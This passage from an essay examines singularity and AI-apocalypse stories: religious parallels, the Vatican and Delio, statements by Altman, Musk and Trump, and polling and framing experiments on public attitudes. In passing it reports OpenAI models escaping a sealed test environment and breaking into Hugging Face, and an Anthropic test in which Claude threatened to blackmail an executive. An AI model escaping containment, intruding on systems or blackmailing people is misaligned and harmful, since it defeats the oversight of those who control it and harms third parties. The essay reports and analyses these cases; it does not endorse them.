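| What is wrong now | Wicked powers rule | Bodies age and brains are slow | Companies are racing to build machines they can't control |
| The break | God intervenes, soon | Machines surpass people within decades | Someone builds superintelligence |
| New world | A heavenly kingdom | Virtual worlds and a universe full of thought | None |
| New bodies | Imperishable ones | Machines or software | None |
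| Who is saved | The righteous | Those who merge with machines or copy their minds | Nobody, unless governments stop the work |
| What guarantees it | God | The evolution of technology | Nothing |

Yudkowsky and Soares share little with the ancient texts except a sudden break. In an extract from his later book, *Futures of Artificial Intelligence*, published by ThePrint, Geraci distinguishes apocalyptic endings from other eschatological ones. In Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thinking, this world ends so that a better one can begin. A Hollywood film in which everything is destroyed is eschatological but not apocalyptic. By that standard, Kurzweil's happy forecast is apocalyptic, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is not.

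Kurzweil and Moravec also resemble the ancient apocalypses less closely than the table suggests. The ancient writers wanted justice and expected their oppressors to be judged. Kurzweil mainly complains about disease, forgetting and death, and in his future a murderer could extend his mind as easily as anyone else. Salvation depends on adopting the technology, rather than on how people have lived, as it does in the apocalypses. Teilhard was closer to the apocalypses on this point, since in one of his two possible endings only those who accept God reach the Omega Point.

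The body is another difficulty, because Christians traditionally expect God to raise and transform it, whereas someone who uploads a mind leaves it behind. In *Mind Uploading and Embodied Cognition*, Lorrimar used research on metaphor in a theological response to the plan to trade "meat" bodies for software. Phrases such as "grasping an idea" and "prices going up" draw on the experience of having hands and standing upright, so a mind without a body might not be able to think as its owner did. Engineers could try to meet this objection by simulating the body as well, as Tipler proposed.

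A list of broad features can also fit things that nobody would call religious. In 1967 the World Health Organization began a campaign to eradicate smallpox within ten years. The campaigners saw a world full of suffering and expected a decisive break by a certain date. They changed people's bodies by vaccinating them, and promised a new age in which nobody would catch the disease. This structure is much the same as in Geraci's texts. The campaign succeeded, and the last natural case occurred in 1977.

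The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied how people respond to these ideas as well as the books themselves. Her article "Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism" draws on fieldwork among transhumanists and groups interested in the singularity, and describes both their hope and their despair. She has also written about Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a member of the web forum LessWrong posted in 2010. He suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible but had not helped to create it, perhaps by tormenting emulations of them. Some readers were badly frightened, and Yudkowsky removed the post.

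Singler compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The comparison is apt because both arguments use an enormous stake to make up for a lack of evidence. But a different god might punish people who believe only out of prudence, just as a different machine might punish the people who helped to build it. Without some reason to expect one god or machine rather than another, the threats cancel out. The religious parallel is useful here because philosophers had found this flaw in Pascal's wager long before anyone posted the basilisk.

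Chatbots now produce stories of this kind too. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) analyses two long conversations between Shanahan and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. One, about consciousness, ran to 43,000 words. In the other, about the end of the world, the model played Maitreya, the future Buddha, and gave a speech about a new age. Shanahan and Singler traced its imagery to scriptures, new religious movements, science fiction and social media. A chatbot that predicts a cosmic destiny for AI has learned the story from human writing, so its agreement with Kurzweil or Teilhard is not independent support for either of them.

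### Can a religious story be true?

In 1931 the Belgian priest and physicist Georges Lemaître proposed that the universe had expanded from a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle, who preferred a universe with no beginning, thought the idea suited religious believers too well. But Lemaître's priesthood was no guide to whether he was right. Evidence for his kind of theory came in 1965, when astronomers reported a faint radiation from every part of the sky that Hoyle's theory could not easily explain.

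Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a claim merely because of where it came from. Resemblance to religion can still affect how much weight other people's belief deserves. If a story is so attractive that many people would tell it whether or not it was true, the fact that they tell it is weak evidence. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds after hearing the story = odds before × (chance of the story if true / chance of the story if false).

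Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that the singularity is coming. If 80 in 100 futurists would predict it when it was coming, and 60 in 100 would predict it even when it wasn't, hearing one predict it should raise your estimate only to about 13 per cent. If only 10 in 100 would predict it when it wasn't coming, your estimate should rise to about 47 per cent. If the story's appeal leads futurists to predict the singularity regardless, their predictions should raise your estimate less, but you would need evidence about machines to go below 10 per cent.

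The long record of failed prophecies is a better reason for doubt. William Miller, an American Baptist preacher, took the 2,300 days in the Book of Daniel to be years and counted them from 457 BC. Since there was no year zero, they ended in 1844. Tens of thousands of people waited for Christ on 22 October of that year. When he did not appear, some decided the date had been right but the event had taken place in heaven.

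Miller's failure counts most heavily against people who reason as he did. A forecaster who measures how much research AI agents can do has better evidence than a number in scripture, though Adams's misuse of square roots showed that forecasters can misuse mathematics as easily as scripture. The record is also biased in the case of extinction, because nobody would survive to record that a prediction had been correct. The comparison with Miller's followers depends on whether forecasters accept a failure. It will be fair if 2030 passes without superhuman intelligence and Vinge's admirers say that the singularity has already happened in some subtler sense.

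In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres traced belief in the singularity to a different source, twentieth-century eugenics. The letters in TESCREAL stand for seven overlapping movements that they argued descend from eugenics and lie behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Besides belief in the singularity, these include transhumanism and longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority. Huxley connects transhumanism to eugenics, since he popularised transhumanism and was president of the British Eugenics Society. Teilhard also favoured eugenics.

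James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had already attacked Torres's use of the label in 2023, comparing it to a conspiracy theory and complaining that it ignored left-wing traditions within transhumanism. The label does group together people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky and Soares are asking governments to halt the work that Kurzweil looks forward to, so shared intellectual origins are a poor guide to what people want now.

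The history of transhumanism gives a reason to ask whose idea of improvement a forecast reflects, and who might count as inferior under it. But Gebru and Torres's strongest argument does not depend on this history. They pointed out that engineers test a product against its intended use, which is impossible for a system that is supposed to do everything. They sensibly recommended building AI tools for defined tasks instead.

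### The Vatican's reply

Catholic leaders also see a resemblance between transhumanism and Christianity, but they conclude that the desire to overcome death is sound and that the technology is a poor substitute for what God offers. The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026) sets out this view in detail. The commission's theologians advise the Vatican's doctrinal department, and Pope Leo XIV approved the document before publication.

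The commission starts from the fact that human beings know they are finite. They can treat their limits as all there is, try to escape into a "fictitious infinity", come to terms with their limits, or live with the tension and hope that God will fulfil them. The commission calls transhumanism's search for immortality through technology a presumption that is "both naive and arrogant". It is harsher about posthumanism, which questions whether there is any fixed human form worth preserving and blurs the boundary between people and machines. The commission considers this a form of escapism that begins by devaluing human beings.

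Christians also hope to become more than they are now. The document's conclusion describes divinisation, or sharing in the life of God, as the way to become truly human. The commission therefore objects to people trying to achieve by themselves what it believes they can only receive as a gift. This position is coherent for a believer, but someone who doesn't expect the gift has less reason to refuse the technology. The document also says that nobody should simply resign themselves to every limitation, but it is hard to decide which limitations people should accept. Most people would call a drug that prevents dementia at 80 medicine, and it isn't obvious at what age taking the same drug would become arrogant.

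Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), a formal letter on AI and the human person, cites the commission's work. Leo contrasts the tower of Babel with the rebuilt walls of Jerusalem, and rejects the idea that human-machine hybrids would be a new stage of evolution. He defends human limits as how people learn to love and to open themselves to God. He also urges people to protect occasions that need physical presence, such as shared meals and visits to the lonely. The Franciscan theologian Ilia Delio replied to the encyclical in the Center for Christogenesis' *Evolution, Technology, and the Divine Ground*, and the National Catholic Reporter carried a version of her essay. She called "remain" the most revealing word in the encyclical, which tells people to "remain profoundly human".

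Leo is right that dependence and weakness can bring people together, but it doesn't follow that people with fewer limits would love less. Life expectancy has roughly doubled in many countries since 1900, and few people think that parents now love their children less because they are more likely to see them grow up.

### Delio's use of Teilhard

Delio agreed with much of the encyclical, including its defence of human limits, but she thought it treated human nature as finished, and she presented Teilhard as a corrective because he asked what humanity was becoming. She contrasted transhumanism, which uses technology to perfect or escape the individual body, with what she called Teilhard's ultrahumanism, in which technology helps minds grow together in love. She also denied that Teilhard's Omega Point is a technological singularity, because it is a personal centre of love and not a machine that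 replaces people. Steinhart and Delio both recommend Teilhard to people thinking about AI, but Steinhart wanted to give transhumanists a Christian ally, while Delio wants Christians to have an alternative to transhumanism.

Delio's contrast does not quite match Teilhard's own vocabulary. In a passage that Steinhart quotes, Teilhard wrote that the "Ultra-Human" would in the end reach "some sort of Trans-Human at the ultimate heart of things", so for him the Trans-Human was the goal. Delio uses the word in its later sense, for a movement that emerged after Teilhard's death.

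Delio and Rome also disagree partly because they use similar terms differently. In Streeter's account of her earlier work, Delio favours the "posthuman", meaning a person who exists through relationships with other people, nature and technology. The commission uses "posthumanism" for something it regards as contempt for humanity. Both sides agree that relationships make people who they are, but they still disagree about how far human nature can change. At a webinar in December 2020, the theologian John Haught, responding to Delio, worried that her picture might lose what is distinctive about human beings.

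Delio argued that people should not treat the next threshold as forbidden, because humanity itself arose when an earlier form of life surpassed itself. Humanity did arise from earlier life, but evolution has also produced parasites and dead ends, and most species that ever lived have left no descendants. Another step could be a disaster for those who take it. Delio acknowledged that the convergence of minds could end in totalitarianism, but she also wrote that to fear the threshold is to fear where Christ is already drawing humanity, which makes caution look like a lack of faith. A Christian could believe in Teilhard's Omega Point and still think that a particular company's machine does not lead to it.

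A reader of Delio's essay recalled Pope Francis's March 2025 message to the Pontifical Academy for Life. In it, the Pope called Teilhard's dialogue with science "partial and unfinished, but daring and inspiring", but also warned that technology will not save us.

Delio's most original claim is that people turn to AI for advice, companionship and even love because they project onto machines a divinity they do not find in themselves. Following the psychologist Carl Jung and the theologian Paul Tillich, she argued that churches left people empty within by teaching them to look for God entirely outside themselves. Loneliness and convenience are simpler explanations, since chatbots are available at any hour. Researchers could test her idea by comparing equally lonely people from different religious backgrounds. If she is right, those who learned to seek God within themselves should be less inclined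 to treat a chatbot as an oracle.

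## Who tells the public these stories, and what does the public expect?

Few people have read Teilhard, Tipler or Vinge. Most hear about the singularity from executives who sell AI, politicians who could regulate it, campaigners who want to stop it, and films. By autumn 2026 nearly two-thirds of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and almost three-quarters were concerned that it could threaten human survival. Far fewer probably expect it to kill everyone. Polls cannot measure how many people got their views from these stories.

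### Altman's gentle singularity

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published *The Gentle Singularity*, one of the most widely read utopian accounts, in June 2025. He began by declaring that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", but he spent most of the essay explaining how ordinary this would feel, because people soon take each new wonder for granted. He expected that in the 2030s people would still love their families and "swim in lakes", and that intelligence and energy would become so plentiful that, with good governance, people could in theory have anything else.

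Altman described three feedback loops. AI already helps researchers to improve AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". The money that AI earns pays for more data centres. Eventually, once people have made the first million humanoid robots in the usual way, those robots might mine the ore, drive the trucks and run the factories needed to make more. These loops are close to Good's feedback process, but Altman did not describe an intelligence explosion.

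Altman's reassurance is hard to reconcile with his opening line. He noted that an exponential curve looks steep ahead and flat behind, but it looks that way from every point, so nobody on it ever crosses a horizon. Vinge's horizon was also a limit on prediction, so a future that someone can forecast correctly a year ahead is not yet the one he described. Altman went on to predict that systems capable of original insights would probably arrive in 2026 and that useful robots might follow in 2027. The first forecast was right. By August 2026 OpenAI was telling officials in Washington that its Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

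Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) put the readership of Sam Altman's "gentle singularity" essay at nearly 600,000 and summed up its thesis as "AI is all upside". That summary is unfair, because Altman expected whole classes of jobs to disappear and wrote that the industry still had to solve the alignment problem, but he did not say what should happen if nobody solves it. The blogger thezvi's *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* thanked him for sharing his thoughts but objected that "the default is for everything to be not fine". The newsletter fasterplease favours rapid growth, but its *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* still called him "hardly a disinterested observer".

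Altman went further on the *Relentless* podcast in July 2026, saying "We are now, like, in the singularity" and predicting that it would be "hugely positive, awesome for the world". A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed environment during a security test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Zahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* that Altman also called some other companies' visions of the future "quite terrifying" and promised to make sure they did not come true.

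Several experts denied that the break-in showed a singularity. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, pointed out that the models were pursuing a task people had set and that OpenAI could still shut them down. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter argued in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) that stories about an agent "going rogue" shift blame from the company whose security failed to the technology. Marcus likewise noted in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that a person at OpenAI had started the test. He did not defend the industry's safety record, and he warned that a future superintelligence could escape control.

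Marcus also complained that the executives never define "singularity". Axios used it for the moment when machines begin to speed up their own development. Altman has a reasonable case by that definition, since AI agents now do a large share of the research at leading companies, but he was premature by Vinge's stricter one, because people still chose the research goals and checked the results. Other executives choose their words more carefully. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has spoken of "the foothills of the singularity", and Amodei prefers "the AI exponential".

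Altman's gradual version is also hard to test. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) observed that if the transformation begins while daily life still seems normal, people could treat every new capability as another sign that it has arrived.

### Musk's abundance and unrest

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, had made the same announcement six months before Altman. "We're in the singularity," he told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis in an interview for StationLM's *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis*. He compared it to an event horizon, a point of no return, and promised "an incredible future of abundance for everyone", according to LaPresse (2026), which also reported a $20 billion investment in xAI and Musk's plans to build millions of humanoid robots a year. Two weeks later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said that AI and robotics,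 both of which he sells, were "the only path" to ending global poverty (Umeh, 2026, *Musk forecasts AI-driven economic boom, predicts machines may outthink humans by 2026*).

His January interview was less cheerful than those quotations suggest. In The Singju Post's (2026) transcript, Diamandis asked how society could reach a "universal high income" instead of social unrest. Musk predicted both, expecting unrest because so much change would terrify people. He also wondered whether anyone would want a future in which they had everything but their work no longer mattered. Teilhard had similarly objected to a paradise of comfort. Later in the interview, Musk still expected AI and robots to "saturate all human desire".

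Electrek (2026) listed Musk's earlier forecasts, including his 2024 prediction that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2025. When it did not, he moved the date to 2026. Electrek suspected that he was using AI to distract from Tesla's falling sales, which the timing supports but does not prove. Musk has also promoted the view that AI could end in catastrophe. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, that called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. He founded xAI the same year.

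### The warnings

Some of the people who warn of catastrophe helped to build the technology. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Soon afterwards he and hundreds of other researchers and executives, including Altman and Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He said the technology's own builders sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Financial Express' *'Fear plays into China's hands'* (2026).

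A few days later, in the essay that proposed a joint slowdown, Amodei gave a narrower warning: within six to twelve months, he feared, a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a serious loss of control, but not extinction. Altman, who had called the singularity "awesome" seven weeks earlier, agreed with him. He wrote that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness", as ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reported.

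### Trump's hoax and guardrails

President Trump responded to the warnings on 14 September with a series of posts on his social network. He called himself the "Hoax Buster", and one post, quoted in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), mocked the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". He compared the warnings to those about climate change, which he also considers a hoax, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference. Huang put him on speakerphone, and the two agreed that people were too alarmed about AI.

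By November Trump sounded milder. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS's *60 Minutes*, as long as they did not leave America in "a deep second position" behind China. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) noted that he was also open to working with Democrats on safeguards.

Trump's tone changed more than his policy did. He had already accepted guardrails on 13 September, the day before he called the risk a hoax. At his golf resort in Ireland, he said "we can put guardrails, we can do this and that", according to KIOS's *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (2026). He did not specify any on either occasion. Ten days after the CBS interview appeared, Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders he opposed "any form of robust regulation".

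Trump has his own version of the utopian frame, in which AI and data centres will drive more growth than oil, gold or the internet. He also has money at stake. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that his 2026 financial disclosures list millions of dollars of share purchases in companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet.

### Do both stories serve the companies?

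Companies benefit from promising paradise because investors want a share of it. Some critics argue that companies also benefit from talk of catastrophe, because a machine that could end the world must be extraordinarily powerful, and the people who built it seem best qualified to control it. James O'Sullivan argued in the magazine *Noema* in December 2025 that both kinds of story make the technology seem inevitable and its makers indispensable. If superintelligence is inevitable, the public can only choose which company to trust with it.

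Rehak (2025) made a related argument about jobs in *AI Narrative Breakdown*. AI does not take anyone's job by itself, he wrote, because managers decide whether to automate the work. When people think of AI as a force of nature, they stop asking who made the decision. This helps the companies that sell AI, and it helps employers because frightened workers accept lower wages.

Rehak also dismissed both salvation and extinction through AI, partly because he thought that all existing systems were narrow tools. That part of his paper now looks dated, because models write software, prove theorems and, as at Hugging Face, find unintended ways to reach a goal. His point about managers still holds, since it depends on who has authority in a company and not on what the machines can do.

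The most systematic evidence comes from Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*. He looked for what he called the techno-supremacy doctrine, an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to social problems, in the writing of executives and investors with great influence over AI. He listed 19 of them and searched for long articles and book chapters they had published since 2017. He chose 14 of an initial 32 texts, two each by seven authors, including Altman, Amodei and the investor Marc Andreessen.

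He labelled individual sentences according to whether they supported or challenged the doctrine. For example, a sentence that promised a utopian future counted for it, and one that proposed a non-technical remedy counted against it. He gave central ideas twice the weight of minor ones and adjusted for the length of the text. If *P* is the resulting score for the doctrine and *A* is the score against it, then

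adherence = *P* − *A*

balance = min(*P*, *A*) / (*P* + *A*).

In his worked example *P* is 10 and *A* is 5, so adherence is 5 and balance is 0.33. A balance of zero means a text is completely one-sided, and 0.5 means the two sides are equal.

The executives differed a great deal. Andreessen's two texts were extremely one-sided in their support for the doctrine, and Altman's 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* also scored very high. A 2023 text by Amodei about Anthropic's safety policy leaned strongly the other way. But in 10 of the 14 texts, the author both promised something close to utopia and presented technology as the main or inevitable cause of progress. In 13, the author acknowledged risks and then justified them, played them down or proposed a technical solution. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* acknowledged no risks.

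*The Gentle Singularity* appeared too late for the study, but it largely follows the pattern. Altman mentions "serious challenges" and then turns to solving the alignment problem and distributing the benefits. He also says society must decide the broad limits on how people use AI, which is not a technical solution.

The scoring makes the pattern look more suspicious than it may be. Pérez-Urbina counted any technical answer to a risk as support for the doctrine, even though some risks do need one, as when an engineer proposes stronger cables for a bridge that might fall. Two texts per author are too few to establish that anyone's beliefs changed, as he recognised. Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text, but they may have been writing for different readers. He also made no claim about how these texts affect the public.

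The main reply to the charge of self-interest is that many people who warn about AI have no stake in the companies. Coxon gave up his job at one, and Hinton left Google. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban the product the companies are trying to build, so their warnings are unlikely to be meant as advertising. Campaigners can gain donations, readers and influence from alarming people, but they would not share in the companies' profits.

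The sincerity of the executives' own warnings is harder to judge. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy. He meant to criticise their business sense, but their willingness to take that risk also suggests that they may be sincere. Shares in AI companies fell around the world on the first trading day after Amodei, Altman and Musk called for slower development. But KIOS quoted David Sacks, one of Trump's technology advisers, as saying that a slowdown would protect the companies from huge legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Large companies may also welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. One day's share prices cannot show whether the companies would gain or lose more in the long run.

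People who dismiss the risks have interests too. Huang sells the chips that companies use to train AI, and Trump owns Nvidia shares. Self-interest is as much a reason to doubt reassurances as warnings. It is a good reason to ask executives for evidence, such as test results that outsiders can check, but it cannot show whether superintelligence would be dangerous.

### What people have seen at the cinema

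Diamandis told Musk that Americans fear the future because Hollywood has shown them "killer AIs and rogue robots". Musk said the world should aim for the future in Roddenberry's *Star Trek*, not the one in Cameron's *The Terminator*. Both men assumed that films shape expectations, and Trump's robots marching into cities could have come from a film.

Films about dangerous machines are almost as old as feature films. Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927) features a destructive robot. In *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal examined 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found four recurring hopes, each paired with a fear. The table adds a film for each pair.

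| Hope | Fear | Film |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality | People lose their humanity | *Transcendence* (2014) |
| Ease, or freedom from work | People become obsolete | *WALL-E* (2008) |
| Gratification | People turn away from one another | *Her* (2013) |
| Dominance over others | The machines rebel | *The Terminator* (1984) |

The pairs help explain why one technology attracts both frames. A machine can free everyone from work only by doing all of it, which also means nobody needs the workers. Musk raised a concern close to the second pair when he questioned whether people would enjoy getting everything they wanted.

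In *"Scary Robots"* (2019), Cave, Dihal and their colleague Kate Coughlan surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,078 people in Britain about these hopes and fears. Only two of the eight stories, the hopes of an easier life and a longer one, made people more excited than concerned. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots, which suggests films had some influence on how people pictured it. But the survey took place before chatbots were common, so many respondents had little direct experience of AI. Hundreds of millions of people have used it since.

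### What the polls asked

In October 2026 AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, reported that 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. Majorities of both Republicans and Democrats chose "too fast". In November Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, and found that negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five.

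This agreement makes it unlikely that one badly worded question produced the result. But people can view AI negatively without believing that the human era is about to end. Someone might answer "too fast" because she fears for her job, dislikes fake videos or has a higher electricity bill. The New Republic cited an August poll in which 75 per cent of people opposed data centres in their own communities. That opposition need not reflect a fear for humanity's survival, since people also oppose airports and rubbish dumps near their homes.

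Diamandis gave Musk and the podcast's listeners an even looser example, a Pew survey in which 45 per cent of Americans said they would rather live in the past and only 14 per cent in the future. He moved straight from the survey to killer robots, although the question, as he described it, did not mention AI.

Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll asked more directly about survival, and 73 per cent of Americans said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten it. This figure combines mild and strong concern about something that could happen. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 per cent could reasonably say they were very concerned, so the poll doesn't show how many people expect extinction.

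Poll results on extinction from AI can differ depending on whether people are asked about concern or likelihood. In an American YouGov poll from April 2023, 46 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. In another American poll that month, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, about 9 per cent considered extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 per cent within fifty. Most people in that survey also said they worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives.

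The two organisations used different samples, so the exact gap is uncertain, and AI has advanced so far since 2023 that both figures are probably out of date, but the difference between the questions remains. A threat to human survival is also a broader idea than the end of the human race, so some of the 27-point rise from YouGov's 46 per cent to Quinnipiac's 73 may come from the wording rather than from greater concern.

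Attitudes also vary between countries. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. Ipsos has usually asked about excitement and nervousness separately, so one person can report both. These questions have usually been about products and services that use AI, so the answers don't show what people think about the singularity. Ipsos also polls mainly online, and in several poorer countries its respondents are more urban and better educated than the general population, which may explain some of the regional difference.

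### Why polls cannot trace a view to a story

A poll can show that people who have watched many films about killer robots are more afraid of AI, but it can't show that the films caused the fear. Anxious people may choose such films, or something else, such as age, may explain both the fear and the viewing. Asking people where they got their opinions helps only a little, because few can remember. Someone who saw *The Terminator* at twelve may sincerely believe their opinion came from last week's news.

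Timing is also poor evidence of what causes public concern. In September 2026, Americans could have heard about Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and Trump's posts. In the months before, AI agents had attacked a company, and other companies had blamed AI for thousands of job losses. If concern rose that autumn, people may have been responding to the warnings, the events or both. The regional differences aren't good evidence of Hollywood's influence, because people in Asia and Latin America watch its films too. People there may be more hopeful because they have seen new technology raise incomes quickly, or because they trust their governments more.

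The public can also influence the storytellers. ABC News described AI as a political liability in September, and Trump spoke more favourably of guardrails after the midterm elections in November. Executives also commission polls, and may promise a gentle singularity because they know people are anxious. To isolate a story's effect, researchers have to choose at random who hears it.

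## Does the framing change what people expect of AI?

Framing changes what people say about AI, at least in the minutes after reading. In the experiments so far, a single sentence changed opinions very little, while an article of about 400 words moved them by up to 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Frightening articles had larger effects than hopeful ones. It is much less certain that these changes last or lead anyone to act.

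### What random assignment adds

If researchers randomly choose who reads a warning about AI, the readers and non-readers will be similar on average in age, temperament and other traits. Any later difference between their opinions that is larger than chance would produce is therefore due to the warning.

A weaker method is to question the same people before and after they read the warning. Their answers may change because of it, but also because they have guessed what the researchers hope to find or thought harder the second time.

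AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, polled 500 Americans for *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. They estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out humanity or take away most of its power. Each then read one of eleven short arguments and gave a second estimate. Twenty per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and the rest kept it the same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

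In an earlier round, the pollsters printed counterarguments under each argument. Three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them, though many said they found the argument fairly compelling. People also gave substantially lower estimates when they answered by choosing from buttons, perhaps because having two buttons for chances below 5 per cent made a low answer seem normal.

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, consisting only of the claim that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It did poorly at raising estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling. AI Impacts called the poll small and scrappy, and it would be unwise to rely on its exact figures. If people find an argument about music a compelling reason to fear for humanity, their ratings of the other ten don't mean much either.

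### Do doomsday headlines distract people?

Some critics say that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence, its present harms, or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

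The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one point and the rest not changing their rating. On a ten-point version of the same question, the rise was 0.31, which could easily have been chance after correcting for the number of tests.

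The correction for multiple tests matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual significance threshold, 69 tests of effects that don't exist would produce three or four false positives. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which is consistent with the headlines distracting them from those harms. That difference narrowly missed significance after the correction, and in the third and largest experiment the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that the headlines distracted readers, though a small effect remains possible.

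In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms, such as biased decisions and lost jobs, than a catastrophe. This was true even of people who had just read five headlines about the end of humanity. People gave the two kinds of harm similar scores for how much they would matter if they happened.

Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI would cause a harm "or be capable of causing" it. This wording combines two beliefs, since someone can think a machine could destroy humanity without expecting it to. The researchers noticed the problem after the first experiment and added a separate question about the next ten years. But their main text doesn't report how much the extinction headlines changed answers to that question, which would be the best evidence of whether people expect the human world to end.

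A rating scale also lets people rate every risk as worrying without having to choose between them. Newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, so talk of extinction could still crowd out other subjects there. Hoes was careful to say, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

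### Human-sounding words and frightening articles

Many researchers object to describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks" or "decides", because they fear this misleads the public. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had people read seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or systems that recommend films and products. Half received versions with human-sounding language. For example, one passage in these versions stated that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", where the plainer version had "the mechanisms behind them".

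A fifth group read a doomsday packet containing extracts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper report of Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's account of a test in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. All the participants lived in the United States and had no background in computing. After the researchers excluded people who failed a reading test, 815 remained, 97 of them in the doomsday group.

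The human-sounding words made little or no difference to the 13 opinions that Hou and colleagues measured, including who is to blame when AI does harm and whether machines will replace doctors. When they combined the two subjects, the evidence favoured no difference for 12 of the opinions and was inconclusive for the other.

The doomsday packet did change some opinions. Its readers took a darker view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing can make AI safe. The researchers expressed the strength of this evidence as a Bayes factor:

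Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is an effect / probability of the data if there is none.

The factor was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. These numbers measure the strength of the evidence that opinions changed, not the size of the change.

It is tempting to conclude that what an article says matters far more than how it says it. That is probably right, but the two results come from different calculations. For the wording, Hou and colleagues compared one group's change with another's:

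wording effect = (after − before, human-sounding) − (after − before, plain).

For the doomsday packet they used only the 97 people who had read it:

doomsday change = after − before.

The second calculation also includes the effects of anything else that happened during the session. This is a particular problem for safety testing, because people answered different questions about it before and after reading, always in the same order. If the later questions tended to produce more doubtful answers, confidence would have appeared to fall whatever people had read. Comparing the doomsday group with the other four groups, which answered the same questions, would show whether the reading itself lowered confidence. The result for society as a whole is more reliable, because that question was the same both times.

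The packet had no clear effect on whether people thought humans would lose control of AI, although its articles described machines seeking power. A larger group might have shown a change. One statement about control was that humans may become unable to turn off sufficiently advanced systems, which is close to what Vinge feared. The packet also does not seem to have changed people's views on whether machines would replace human workers.

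People who read the doomsday framing used more human-sounding language when they described a conversation with a chatbot. Hou and colleagues called the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor was 2.7, and elsewhere they described 2.9 as weak.

### Does hope work as well as fear?

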